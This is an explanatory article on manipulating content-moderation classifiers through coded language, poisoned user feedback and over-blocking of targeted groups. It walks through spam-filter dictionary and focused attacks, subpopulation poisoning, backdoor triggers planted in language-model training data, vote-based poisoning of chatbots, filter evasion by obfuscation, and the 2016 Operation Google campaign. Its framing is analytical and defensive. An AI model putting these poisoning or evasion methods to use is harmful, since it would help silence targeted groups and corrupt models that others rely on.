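# Adversarial manipulation of content-moderation classifiers: coded language, poisoned feedback and the over-blocking of targeted groups

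## How a moderation classifier learns from users and how they can mislead it

Content moderation is deciding which messages, images and accounts may stay on an online platform. Large platforms give most of this work to moderation classifiers, models that score how likely an item is to break a rule. The gaming platform Roblox runs an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day through such classifiers, and Roblox (2025) estimated that moderating them by hand would take hundreds of thousands of moderators working around the clock. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), writing from inside Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, say in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that automated systems now decide essentially every item within their scope unless the law requires a human decision.

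As slang changes and new insults appear, platforms keep adjusting their moderation classifiers by training them on feedback: user reports, votes, moderators' decisions and the results of appeals. Where user reports are part of that feedback, anyone who can file one has a little influence over what the classifier will later flag. Hostile users can use that influence to teach the classifier something false. They can also study what it already flags and word their messages to avoid being flagged. The people whose messages are then removed often belong to the group the attackers were targeting. Skewed training data or a deliberate decision by the platform can cause the same harm without any attacker.

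### From score to training data

Suppose a user writes "the gays have taken over quiz night again" in a public channel. It could be a friendly joke or a sneer.

The classifier first gives the message confidence scores for different kinds of abuse. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, reports that such services usually return these scores and leave the customer to decide what to do with them. If the message scores 0.62 for hate speech and the platform's threshold for acting is 0.80, the message stays up. At 0.79, a cautious platform might send it to a person for review. Above the threshold, the platform could delete it, hold it back, put it behind an age barrier or stop recommending it. Meta (2022) describes a similar division in its own systems, where one model predicts whether a post is hate speech and separate enforcement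 software deletes it, demotes it or sends it to a reviewer. A platform can therefore become stricter without changing the model, for example by lowering its threshold.

A moderation classifier can learn from messages that users report. Reports lead to only a minority of removals. Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023) says that, for most categories, the company's technology found over 90 percent of the content it acted on before anyone reported it. But reports concentrate on what the classifier missed. Roblox's *Major Updates to In-Game Reporting Tools* (2026) explains that player reports help the company train its systems on offensive new slang and new ways of breaking the rules. Because the classifier has few examples of a new expression, a handful of misleading ones should affect its judgments more than they would for an old and common insult.

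The report need not reach a person. According to Meta (2024), software settles the reports it can analyse, and human reviewers see first the posts that are most severe, spread fastest or seem likeliest to break a rule. The classifier's own scores thus influence which messages yield new labels, an effect that can build up over repeated retraining. Suppose this message does reach a reviewer. She does not know the people in the channel, takes the joke for a sneer, removes it and marks which policy it broke. That mark helps to train the models that search for harmful content, in what Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022) calls a "human-technology feedback loop". (Meta has since begun to test more advanced AI systems in parts of its enforcement, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026).)

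If a reviewer mistakes a joke for a violation, the author can appeal, and a second reviewer may restore the message. Roblox adds such overturned decisions to its training set, which gives the classifier a better chance of judging similar messages correctly. If the author doesn't appeal, a platform that trains on every reviewer decision will train its classifier on the first reviewer's mistake as if it were correct.

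Retraining takes time, and some platforms have looked for faster ways to learn from users. Roblox said in 2025 that it was exploring rules generated automatically from user reports. Twitch, the live-streaming platform, had built a fast feedback loop into its chat filter, AutoMod, years earlier. Petrocelli (2017) explained in *AutoMod 2.0* that when a channel's moderators approve a message the filter has held, the flagged term is allowed for an hour. A second approval allows it for a day, a third for seven days and a fourth permanently. A denial before then restarts the sequence. His example was "Carl Sagan", which an early version of AutoMod misclassified as a very bad word.

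### Which signals become labels

A classifier learns from example messages, each labeled as breaking the rule or not. Labels can come from user reports, reviewers' decisions, moderators' approvals and appeal results, and different people decide the label in each case. If a platform counts a report as a label, the reporter decides it. If a reviewer decides first, the reporter only chooses which message the reviewer looks at. A reporter who wants a false label then has to hope the reviewer makes a mistake, which is more likely when the message is ambiguous.

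Platforms disclose little about how they use feedback to train their classifiers. Meta states that every reviewer decision trains its technology. Roblox names overturned appeals and user reports as sources of examples, but does not say in its 2025 or 2026 post whether a reported message can enter the data as a violation before anyone has checked it, or how much weight one account's reports can carry. Roblox does describe how it checks its labels in general. Policy experts pick a reference set by hand, several people label the same examples, and the company treats agreement below 80 percent as a sign that the policy or the training may be confusing. Companies that sell ready-made classifiers can disclose even less. Hartmann and colleagues could list a model type for only one of the five services they audited.

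Appeals are the main way for a wrongly removed message to return as a correction, but they catch only some of the errors. Agarwal and colleagues express this as an inequality. Let *R* be the number of removals that a platform reverses on appeal, and *F* the number that were wrong by the platform's own rules. If every reversal corrects a wrong removal, then *F* ≥ *R*. If a share *ε* of the reversals were made for other reasons, such as goodwill or new evidence, then *F* ≥ (1 − *ε*)*R*. In their invented example, a platform makes 1,000,000 removals and reverses 47,000, so with *ε* at zero, at least 4.7 percent of removals were wrong. The true figure could be far higher, because the inequality does not limit how many of the uncontested removals were wrong.

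Agarwal and colleagues add that populations that appeal less get less protection from this kind of check. The same should also hold for training if corrections reach the data through appeals, because a community that has given up appealing contributes no corrections.

### Error rates by group

A false positive is a permitted message that the classifier flags, and a false negative is an abusive message that it misses. The false positive rate is the share of permitted messages that are flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of abusive messages that are missed. The table applies these definitions to 10,000 invented messages, 9,000 from a larger group and 1,000 from a smaller one. In each group, one message in ten is abusive.

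| | Larger group | Smaller group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted, left up | 7,938 | 630 | 8,568 |
| Permitted, flagged (false positives) | 162 | 270 | 432 |
| Abusive, flagged | 810 | 90 | 900 |
| Abusive, missed (false negatives) | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| False positive rate | 2% | 30% | 4.8% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Accuracy | 97.2% | 72% | 94.7% |

The classifier's accuracy, the share of all messages it gets right, is 94.7 percent. But a permitted message from the smaller group is fifteen times as likely to be flagged as one from the larger group, and three in four of the messages flagged in the smaller group (270 of 360) broke no rule.

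Hartmann and colleagues found such a gap in Google's moderation service. They tested it on ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection of hateful and harmless statements about minority groups, and its overall false positive rate was 39.1 percent. Of 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless, the service flagged 385, including at least 185 of the harmless ones. The groups here are the people a statement mentions, who may not be the people who wrote it. Live traffic contains far less abuse than a half-and-half test set, so these are not the rates to expect on a real platform, but the gap between this group and the average is still worrying.

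These rates also depend on the threshold. On the same collection, Perspective, a toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, flagged only 1.2 percent of the harmless statements but missed 75.4 percent of the hateful ones. Despite missing so many, it scored a randomly chosen hateful statement higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 83 percent of the time. A lower threshold would have caught more of the hateful statements but also flagged more of the harmless ones.

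Outsiders can seldom make such a table for a real platform. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and the largest must break the accuracy figures down by language. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports in the EU's common format, which cover the second half of 2025. For user content, YouTube reported an accuracy of 98.9 percent and a recall (the share of violations that the classifier catches) of 0.15 percent. Accuracy can be high despite low recall when violations are rare. On the standard definitions, YouTube's figures fit a sample in which about 1.1 percent of items broke a rule and the classifier missed nearly all of them, so a program that flagged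 nothing would have had the same accuracy.

The standard definitions may not apply because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, the law does not define "accuracy". A platform may calculate it as the share of decisions not overturned on appeal, so granting fewer appeals would improve its score. The breakdown by language is also incomplete. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest reported by neither. Even a complete breakdown would reveal little about groups, because the figure for English is an average over everyone who writes in it. Agarwal and colleagues warn that removal and appeal counts cannot show discrimination, because that requires comparisons across people that such records do not support.

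### Evasion and poisoning

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), groups attacks on classifiers by when they happen. Evasion happens after training, when the attacker disguises a message without altering the classifier. The disguise can be a misspelling, a code word or a dogwhistle (an expression that most readers find innocent but insiders recognize as hostile). If it works, the classifier misses a message it should have flagged, which is a false negative. Data poisoning happens during training, when the attacker puts false or misleading examples or labels in the data. The effect appears later, often on messages that other people write.

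Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms*, make the same distinction, and their example of poisoning is an attack that makes a model classify harmless speech as toxic. They also ran design workshops with 18 participants, including moderators, specialists in online hate and people who had sent abuse and regretted it. The workshops identified a risk that hostile users would manipulate the models to make the harm worse, but this is a forecast by informed people, not evidence that anyone has done it.

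Attempts to evade a classifier can also affect its training. Once moderators recognise a code word and label the messages that contain it as abuse, those messages become training examples, whether or not the users who wrote them meant to influence the classifier.

Availability poisoning, as NIST calls it, makes a classifier perform badly overall. The simplest method is label flipping, or supplying examples with the wrong label. The attacker may need to poison a large share of the training data, and operators can usually detect the attack because standard performance measures drop sharply. Poisoning aimed at one person or group is much harder to detect. NIST describes attacks on a subpopulation, a set of examples that share a feature, in which the attacker needs only a small number of false examples, proportional to the subpopulation's size.

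The invented figures above show how hard this could be to notice. If the smaller group had started with the same 2 percent false positive rate as the larger one, overall accuracy would have been 97.2 percent. Raising the group's rate to 30 percent lowers overall accuracy by two and a half points. For a group that wrote one message in a hundred, the drop would be a quarter of a point, which an operator could easily mistake for noise.

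Attackers also differ in whether they try to make a classifier allow more content or block more. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), which discusses Google's defences, describes spammers who reported masses of spam in Gmail as "not spam" so that the filter would let more of it through. Bursztein distinguishes this from "feedback weaponization", where people use complaint tools against legitimate users, and warns, "Any feedback mechanism will be weaponized to attack legitimate users and content."

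Bursztein classes both as poisoning, which is a little too broad. In one of his examples, a group from the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app. Those ratings could do damage without any classifier learning from them. The same is true of mass reporting, which means coordinated or repeated reports intended to get content or an account removed whether or not it breaks a rule. Mass reporting becomes poisoning only when the reports, or the decisions that follow from them, enter the training data.

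His remedies address both problems. A platform can limit how many training examples one user supplies, run a new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic before switching over, and release it only if it classifies a fixed set of known cases correctly. Feedback alone should never trigger a penalty. The fixed set helps a targeted group only if it includes that group's ordinary messages.

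### Four routes to over-blocking

Over-blocking is a high rate of false positives, overall or for one group. An attacked group can end up over-blocked in any of four ways, and only one of them, false reports, requires an attacker who targets the feedback. An auditor who finds a high rate cannot tell from the rate alone which of these caused it. The auditor would also need the history of the labels, the list of rules and the dates on which the platform changed its thresholds.

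False reports can become training labels when hostile users report a group's ordinary messages as abuse and the platform treats those reports, or hurried decisions based on them, as correct. Once retrained, the classifier flags similar messages that nobody has reported.

When abusive messages often name a group, a classifier can learn to treat the name as a sign of abuse. Words that name groups, such as "gay" or "Muslim", are called identity terms. Suppose 60% of the training messages that contain an identity term are attacks, compared with 10% of the other messages. The term alone can then raise a message's score, even when members of the group use it about themselves.

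A platform's rule against coded abuse may also block innocent messages. For example, moderators may learn that an everyday word has a hostile second meaning and block the word. If few of its uses are abusive (a low base rate), most of the blocked messages will be harmless.

Finally, a platform may lower its threshold during a crisis, when it fears missing abuse more than removing too much. Even if the model has not changed, the platform then removes messages that scored just under the old threshold, and a group whose ordinary speech already scored high loses the most.

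## Poisoning experiments on spam filters and abuse classifiers

Misleading training examples can make a filter block legitimate messages, and researchers showed this on email before they turned to abuse classifiers. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked SpamBayes, a free spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They imagined an organization that retrains the filter about once a week on the mail its staff receive, so anyone who emails the staff can add to the training data.

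The attacker in these experiments cannot control the labels. Every attack email enters the training data correctly labeled as spam, and the damage comes from the words it contains.

### How a spam filter learns to block legitimate mail

SpamBayes learns, for each word, how strongly it points to spam. Let *S* and *H* be the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and let *s* and *h* be the numbers of each that contain the word *w*. The word's raw score is

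*P*(*w*) = (*s*/*S*) / (*s*/*S* + *h*/*H*)

A word that is equally common in spam and legitimate mail scores 0.5, and a word that appears only in spam scores 1. Because one or two sightings of a word are weak evidence, SpamBayes pulls the scores of rare words towards a starting value *x*:

*f*(*w*) = (*k*·*x* + *n*·*P*(*w*)) / (*k* + *n*)

Here *n* is the number of training messages that contain the word, and *k* sets how much evidence it takes to move the score away from *x*. To judge a new message, the filter takes up to 150 of its words, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and combines their scores into one number between 0 and 1. By default, it labels the message legitimate if that number is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" if it is in between.

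Suppose a building firm trains the filter on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages. The name of a supplier, Halvorsen, appears in 40 legitimate messages and 2 spam messages, so its raw score is 0.048. With *x* at 0.5 and *k* at 1, the adjusted score is 0.058, a strong sign of legitimate mail. An attacker then adds 100 spam messages containing the name to the training data. The name now appears in 102 of 5,100 spam messages, or 2 percent, and still in only 0.8 percent of the legitimate ones. Its raw score rises to 0.714 and its adjusted score to 0.713, which makes it a sign of spam, although the attacker supplied only about 1 percent of the training data.

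The same 100 messages would have little effect on a common word. If "meeting" appears in 1,000 legitimate messages and 100 spam ones, its raw score rises only from 0.09 to 0.16. Rare words are the easiest to poison, and most of a small community's own vocabulary would be rare in a large platform's training data.

Nelson and colleagues tested what they call a dictionary attack, in which an attacker who knows only the language of the victim's mail fills each message with a whole dictionary. They used a public collection of 92,189 emails, built around real mail from the energy company Enron. One version of the attack used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, and did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. When 101 Usenet-based attack emails made up 1 percent of a training set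 of about 10,000, the filter misclassified 36 percent of legitimate mail. The researchers judged that most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter on at that point.

The 1 percent figure makes the attack look a little more efficient than it was. Each attack email had tens of thousands of words, so at 2 percent of messages, the attack emails contained more than six times as many words as all the genuine mail. A chat service that limits messages to a few hundred characters would be much harder to attack this way.

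The focused attack needs far fewer words because it is meant to block one message that the attacker expects. In the paper's example, a contractor tries to stop a rival's bid from reaching a customer by sending the customer spam that mentions the rival's company, products and employees. Nelson and colleagues tested the attack on 20 randomly chosen legitimate emails, with a clean training set of 5,000 messages and 300 attack emails. (They describe 300 as 16 percent of the original training mail, but it is 6 percent.) When the attacker guessed only 30 percent of the words in the target email, the filter's verdict changed for 60 percent of the targets. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32 percent of the time.

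Partial guesses work because the attack sharply raises the scores of words the attacker includes but only slightly lowers the scores of words the attacker leaves out. The omitted words' scores fall because the training data now contains more spam without them. In the Halvorsen example, a missed word with the same history would drop from 0.048 to 0.047.

The paper's main defence, Reject On Negative Impact, tests each new message before the filter learns from it. The operator trains the filter on a sample of 20 messages, once with the new message and once without, and compares how many of 50 known messages each version classifies correctly. After five rounds with different samples, the operator discards the new message if it lowered accuracy too much. In a small trial, this caught every dictionary attack email and rejected no ordinary spam. On average, each attack email reduced the number of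 legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8, and no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. When someone on the SpamBayes mailing list suggested building the defence into the filter, Van Gasse (2008) replied in *interesting paper* that he already did something like it intuitively when he trained his filter by hand.

The defence could not tell focused attack emails from ordinary spam. The rival's bid has not arrived yet, so it is not among the 50 known messages, and the filter's accuracy on them may not change at all. A platform that tests each new classifier on a fixed set of known cases can miss a focused attack for the same reason.

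Nelson and colleagues also tried recalculating the two thresholds after each round of training, reasoning that a dictionary attack raises the scores of all messages without changing their order. The filter then put no legitimate mail in the spam folder, but it labeled almost all the real spam "unsure", even when the attacker controlled only 1 percent of the training mail.

Every label in these experiments was true, so checking reports for honesty would not have helped. On a social platform, hostile users could fill real abuse with a group's everyday words. Moderators would label it correctly, but a classifier could still learn to associate those words with abuse. A 2016 campaign called Operation Google tried to turn ordinary words into slurs. SpamBayes is an extreme case because it scores each word without considering the sentence around it. A classifier that takes context into account should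 be harder to mislead this way, although experiments on such classifiers have found other weaknesses.

### Attacks on one group

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied how far an attacker could damage a classifier's performance on one group while leaving it intact for everyone else. They call the rise in the error rate inside the chosen group "target damage" and the rise outside it "collateral damage". Their attacker can add training examples but not remove them, and sees neither the real training data nor the finished model's parameters. Using similar data from another source, the attacker finds examples that resemble the group's, mislabels them and adds them to the training set.

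The group can be one that people would recognize, such as an age bracket, or a cluster of examples that a neural network represents in similar ways. Clusters were usually easier to attack. The researchers suggest that the attack works best when the model already separates the group from other examples, because the model can then learn something false about the group without changing its other predictions.

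One test used BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to sort film reviews into positive and negative. All its layers had been retrained on 12,500 reviews, and before the attack it was right 91.3 percent of the time. The table gives the rise in its error rate, in percentage points, for the clusters where it rose most.

| False examples added per genuine example in the group | Most damaged cluster | Average of the five most damaged |
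|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 20.4 | 12.9 |
| 2 | 50.6 | 30.3 |

The most damaged cluster had about 129 reviews, so two false examples for each genuine one come to roughly 260, or 2 percent of the training set. The error rate for reviews outside the attacked clusters never rose by a full percentage point.

These are the worst results from a sample of clusters, and the attacks would have affected a typical cluster less. When Jagielski and colleagues retrained only BERT's last layers, even the worst cluster's error rate rose by less than 5 points until the attacker added two false examples per genuine one. The attacks generally did more harm when more layers were retrained, perhaps because those models learn finer distinctions between groups.

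The researchers also targeted recognizable demographic groups. One model used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The attack reduced its accuracy on Black women whose education had ended with high school from 91.4 to 76.7 percent. For a model that guessed gender from photographs, accuracy fell from 100 to 60 percent on people over 60 whom the dataset classed as Latino or Middle Eastern. That drop was the same for every amount of poisoned data the researchers used, which suggests that the test set held very few such photographs.

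Existing defences helped unevenly. TRIM repeatedly drops the training examples that the model fits worst. On the photographs, it eliminated a 48-point rise in one cluster's error rate but left another cluster slightly worse off than with no defence. Another method looks for poisoned examples in the model's internal representations. In one test, it found all of them but threw out 25.7 percent of the data. The cluster's error rate still rose by 18.8 points, compared with 22.2 points without the defence, and the error rate for everyone else rose by 3.8 points.

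Jagielski and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, no automatic defence can work. The proof concerns learning methods that judge each group only by that group's own training examples. If an attacker matches a group's genuine examples with an equal number of false ones, such a method cannot determine from the data alone which set is genuine. For the smallest group, an attack of less than twice its expected number of examples is enough, with high probability. If that group contributes 1 percent of a training set of a million messages, fewer than 20,000 false examples could be enough.

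Real models do not follow the assumption exactly. Even at the highest dose, no group's accuracy fell to zero in the experiments. The proof also leaves out human judgment. The researchers suggest using a varied, carefully labeled test set to reveal a drop in one group's accuracy, but whoever builds it has to know which groups might be attacked.

*FABLE* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar idea to abuse classifiers, which the earlier tests did not cover. The attacker is an insider who can see the training data and knows the type of model. They pick harmless posts that belong to a minority group, add a marker word to each and change the label to "abusive". The researchers used one dataset of 16,672 online comments tagged as Black or White and another of 6,883 tweets tagged as male or female. They attacked ordinary classifiers and a version of BERT with training meant to reduce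 bias.

| Data and model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, BERT | 73.6% | 65.2% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Comments, BERT with bias reduction | 72.7% | 64.9% | 1.1 | 10.3 |
| Tweets, BERT | 89.0% | 83.8% | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Tweets, BERT with bias reduction | 87.3% | 75.2% | 10.8 | 19.2 |

The gap is the percentage-point difference between the two groups in the share of posts the classifier flagged. It grew in every row, and it grew most where the model had extra training against bias. That training does not appear to protect a model from poisoned labels and, in this experiment, may have made the attack more effective.

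The gap counts abusive and harmless posts together, so it does not measure the false positive rate, which is the share of the minority group's harmless posts that the classifier blocked. The results for comments are also weaker than they look, because only 27.4 percent of those comments were toxic. A program that flagged nothing would have been right 72.6 percent of the time, about as often as the classifiers before the attack. Liang and colleagues call their attack difficult to detect, but it lowered every model's accuracy by at least five points, a drop that most operators would investigate.

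*The perils of stealthy data poisoning attacks in misogynistic content moderation* (Enneifer, Baccini and colleagues, 2025) examines an adversary who wants to get particular misogynistic comments past the classifier. An attack succeeds in these experiments when the classifier misses abuse, so the study is not evidence that poisoning can get harmless speech blocked.

This adversary poisons the training data using comments already in it, so the attack needs no odd phrases or marker words. For any comment the classifier judges, some training examples push the classifier towards the right answer and others towards the wrong one. Enneifer and colleagues call the second kind "opponents" and draw on TracIn, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a given prediction. The adversary finds the opponents of the comment it wants to get through and adds copies or paraphrases of them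 to the training data.

Enneifer and colleagues found on two datasets that a small fraction of malicious training examples could be enough to change a classifier's verdict on a comment chosen by the attacker, while the classifier performed almost as well as before on everything else. The attack also transferred from one model to another, so the attacker may not need to know which model the platform uses. Defenders would have trouble spotting the malicious examples by reading them, because they look like the rest of the training data.

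In principle, an attacker could use the same search to get a harmless comment blocked. This would probably be harder than keeping their own comment up, because they would have to guess what the other person will write. In the spam experiments, guessing 30 percent of the words was often enough, but that filter only counted words.

### Poisoned language models

BERT and the larger language models that followed it learn from a huge body of general text before anyone trains them to recognize abuse. An attacker could therefore poison that text long before a moderation team gets the model.

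Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents across the model sizes they tested. Researchers had assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which for a large model means an enormous number of documents. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted documents designed to make the models produce gibberish after a certain trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, those 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the training text.

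They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a finished model, training it further on a smaller set of examples to change its behavior. This is closer to how a company would turn a language model into a moderation classifier. But in a separate test, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

A platform should therefore not rely on the volume of its training data to dilute an attack. But the finding does not mean that 250 false reports could teach a classifier to flag a group's everyday speech. The trigger was a string that hardly ever occurs in normal text, so no clean examples contradicted the poisoned ones. A word that a community uses every day appears in thousands of harmless messages, which counteract the poisoned ones, as the legitimate uses of "meeting" did in the spam filter. New slang has little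 of this protection because few harmless messages in the training data contain it.

Poisoned examples meant for one task can also affect another. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), researchers planted examples that led a model to treat the name "James Bond" as a sign of positive feeling in reviews. When tested on toxicity and insults, the model also classed abusive messages containing the name as harmless. Some of the planted examples had correct labels, and adding more of these increased the model's errors. Stopping the training early reduced the effect. A platform that builds its classifier on someone else's model could inherit a weakness like this even if its own data contains no false labels.

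In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes of chatbot users, which some companies use to train their models. The attacker is an ordinary user who cannot write training examples directly, since the model writes every answer. But the user can ask a question that the model sometimes answers truthfully and sometimes falsely, and then vote for the false answer. After a few hundred such exchanges, models with 7 billion parameters repeated the falsehood in different contexts. The researchers planted invented animals, fake financial news and insecure code.

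The most striking results come from an easier version of the attack, in which the researchers put 200 false examples straight into a training set of 2,000. The model then chose the falsehood in 97 percent of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93 percent of open ones. Its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 percent. The researchers wrote the false examples themselves, which a user with only a vote could not do. They also simulated the honest users with a public dataset, so the study does not show how many hostile voters it would take to change a chatbot with millions of users.

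A vote on an answer and a report on a message are both labels that users supply. Hostile users of a social platform have more power in one respect, because they can write a message from one account and report it from another, choosing both the example and the label. However, a platform can have a reviewer check reports before they enter the training data, which the experiment did not do. Platforms need some safeguard, because the models in the study showed no outward sign that anything had changed.

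Poisoned examples are also difficult to find afterwards. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Δ-Influence* that methods for tracing a model's behavior back to its training examples often fail to identify the poisoned ones, and they propose an improved method. *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* reports an attack that gets past even unrealistically strong filtering of the dataset. A platform that cannot reliably find bad examples by inspecting them one at a time can look at who supplied them.

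### Estimating which users to trust

In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested whether a system could learn from honest users ("helpers") while ignoring trolls. Each simulated user supplied about ten messages, labeled "safe" or "unsafe". Half the users were helpers, who always gave the correct label, and the other half were trolls of one type or another. The researchers trained a small classifier on 200 of these messages and tested it on 1,000 correctly labeled ones.

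The defences all compare users' labels with a model's predictions. The system splits the training data into parts, trains a model on all but one part and uses it to predict the labels in the part left out. It can then discard each label that differs from the prediction, or discard everything from users who disagree with the model more often than some limit. The most successful method dropped the worst users entirely and removed individual suspicious labels from the rest.

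The table shows the final classifier's error rates, averaged over safe and unsafe messages. The last column is for a hypothetical system that removes exactly the right examples.

| What the trolls do | No defence | Remove labels only | Remove users and labels | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the wrong label 80% of the time | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Mark everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
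| Mark everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Post disguised abuse and mark it safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

When all the users were helpers, the error rate was 4 percent. Of the trolls in the study, those who mark everything unsafe are most like people who file false reports, and the combined method cut the error rate against them by more than half. Judging labels one at a time hardly helped, because a wrong label looks much like an honest mistake unless it is one of many in a row from the same user.

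In the last row, every defence either made the classifier worse or left it no better. The trolls in this row write abuse without swear words or other obvious signs, and no one in the training data labels such messages correctly, so the model has no examples that would teach it they are abusive. Coded abuse would present much the same problem.

Ju and colleagues also tried a gentler rule, which gives each label a score:

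score = *α* × (trust in this label) + (1 − *α*) × (average trust in the user's other labels)

Trust in a label is the probability that the model assigns to it. If a user marks a message as safe and the model assigns a 90 percent probability that it is unsafe, trust in that label is 0.1. If trust in the user's other labels averages 0.8 and *α* is 0.5, the score is 0.45. The system removes labels that score below a chosen limit, so a doubtful label is more likely to be kept if the user is generally reliable. The researchers tried this rule on 527 messages that members of the public had sent to BlenderBot 3, Meta's experimental chatbot, and it picked out low-quality messages better than judging each message separately. The users had not labeled anything, so a ready-made safety classifier scored the messages themselves.

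All these methods discard some honest feedback. Against the trolls who marked everything unsafe, the combined method found 97 percent of the examples it was meant to catch, but those examples made up only 44 percent of what it removed. When there were no trolls, it raised the error rate from 4 to 5 percent by discarding labels from helpers.

On a real platform, those losses would probably fall unevenly. In the benchmark, each message has one correct label, and every honest user gives it. But honest people disagree about what counts as abuse, and these methods cannot distinguish a user who disagrees with the model on principle from one who is lying.

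Suppose a platform ignores any user whose labels differ from its model's more than 30 percent of the time. A gay user labels ten messages from a forum he knows well. Four contain a reclaimed slur, meaning one that members of the group it was aimed at now use without hostility. He marks all four as permitted, but the model, trained mostly on examples of the word in attacks, scores them as abuse. His labels differ from the model's 40 percent of the time, so the platform discards all ten. The next model will be trained without four of the few examples that could have shown the word's friendly use.

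A stronger model would not necessarily solve this. *Using psychological theory to ground guidelines for the annotation of misogynistic language* (2026) bases its labeling rules on psychological research and compares annotators' labels with those of large language models. The models struggled to match the annotators, largely because the models reflected mainstream views of misogyny. A platform that judged users' reliability by their agreement with such a model would trust people with mainstream views more than people who had learned to recognize less obvious forms of misogyny.

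The platform could avoid some of the damage by sending disputed labels to a reviewer who knows the community, and by measuring users' accuracy on messages that members of the group had helped to label. Neither step would catch a careful liar. A hostile user who labels 38 messages honestly and falsely reports two harmless posts by gay users disagrees with a good model only 5 percent of the time. If the model already flags too many of that group's posts, the false reports may match its output and make the liar look more reliable. Scoring each user separately on messages about each group could expose the pattern, but few users label enough messages for that.

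## Operation Google, 2016: an attempt to turn ordinary words into slurs

In September 2016, users of the message board 4chan tried something close to the dictionary attack on a real moderation classifier. They planned to fill racist messages with an ordinary word, "Google", until the classifier labeled the word itself as abusive.

Operation Google targeted Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective. On 19 September, Rowe (2016) reported in *Google Is Fighting Internet Trolls With AI* that the team at Jigsaw claimed it was 92 percent accurate and considered it better than human moderators. A list of code words then appeared on /pol/, 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. "Google" was to mean Black people and "Skype" was to mean Jews, with other brand names for other groups. Mic's *4chan's new racist code* dates the list to 21 September. Hine and colleagues (2016), in *Kek, Cucks,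 and God Emperor Trump*, date the thread that launched the operation to 22 September.

### Two aims that conflict

Mic described the code as a way to discuss racist ideas without attracting the attention of Twitter's abuse team, which would make it evasion. BuzzFeed News' *Racist Social Media Users Have A New Code To Avoid Censorship* gave the same explanation but added that the users wanted Google to filter out its own name. Couts, in *Racist trolls are using code words to screw over Google*, distinguished between these two aims. He wrote that the users didn't want to keep the code secret at first. Their aim was data poisoning, because they hoped Conversation AI would learn to link "Google" with the slur it replaced, so that Google would end up censoring itself.

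The aims of evading moderation and poisoning the classifier conflict, because poisoning works only once the classifier and the moderators recognize the code, and by then it no longer evades them. The code was poorly hidden, since the list was posted on a public board and reprinted in the press. When Mic asked Twitter how users should report tweets written in the code, a spokesperson replied with links to the company's abuse policy and to an online encyclopedia's page about Operation Google.

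The participants never settled on one aim. According to Couts, many began to use the code words in earnest. The New Statesman found posters who doubted the plan would work, since the AI could use context to tell a slur from a company name. As a fallback, they wanted to get people to use "Google" as a slur, as revenge on the company. One told the others to use the word "casually", as if everyone already did. Others on the board opposed the idea as self-censorship.

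Anyone who only wanted to get abuse past the classifier had easier methods. In February 2017, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues tested Perspective's public demonstration for *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017). A sentence calling people stupid scored 86 percent for toxicity. Adding a full stop inside the word ("st.upid") lowered the score to 2 percent, and readers could still understand the sentence without learning a code.

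### How far the campaign spread

On 22 September, "google" appeared on /pol/ at more than five times its normal rate, and "Skype" at almost twice its normal rate. Hine and colleagues found that the burst was over by 26 September, although both words stayed somewhat more common than before. Use of the slurs they were supposed to replace did not noticeably change, so posters had apparently adopted the code words alongside the slurs.

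The campaign was much smaller on Twitter. Hine and colleagues searched a 1 percent sample of public tweets for five of the campaign's hashtags. On the busiest day, the most popular one appeared in 5 of about 3 million sampled tweets, which suggests around 500 tweets across Twitter. This count misses anyone who used "Google" as a slur without a hashtag, which the advice to be casual would have encouraged.

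Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017), in *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, searched for the code words themselves and found that hateful uses peaked around 4 October, more than a week after the burst on /pol/ had ended. The code therefore outlived the raid, at least for a while. (A simple classifier they trained could tell hostile uses from ordinary ones about 79 percent of the time.)

### Whether the messages could reach the classifier

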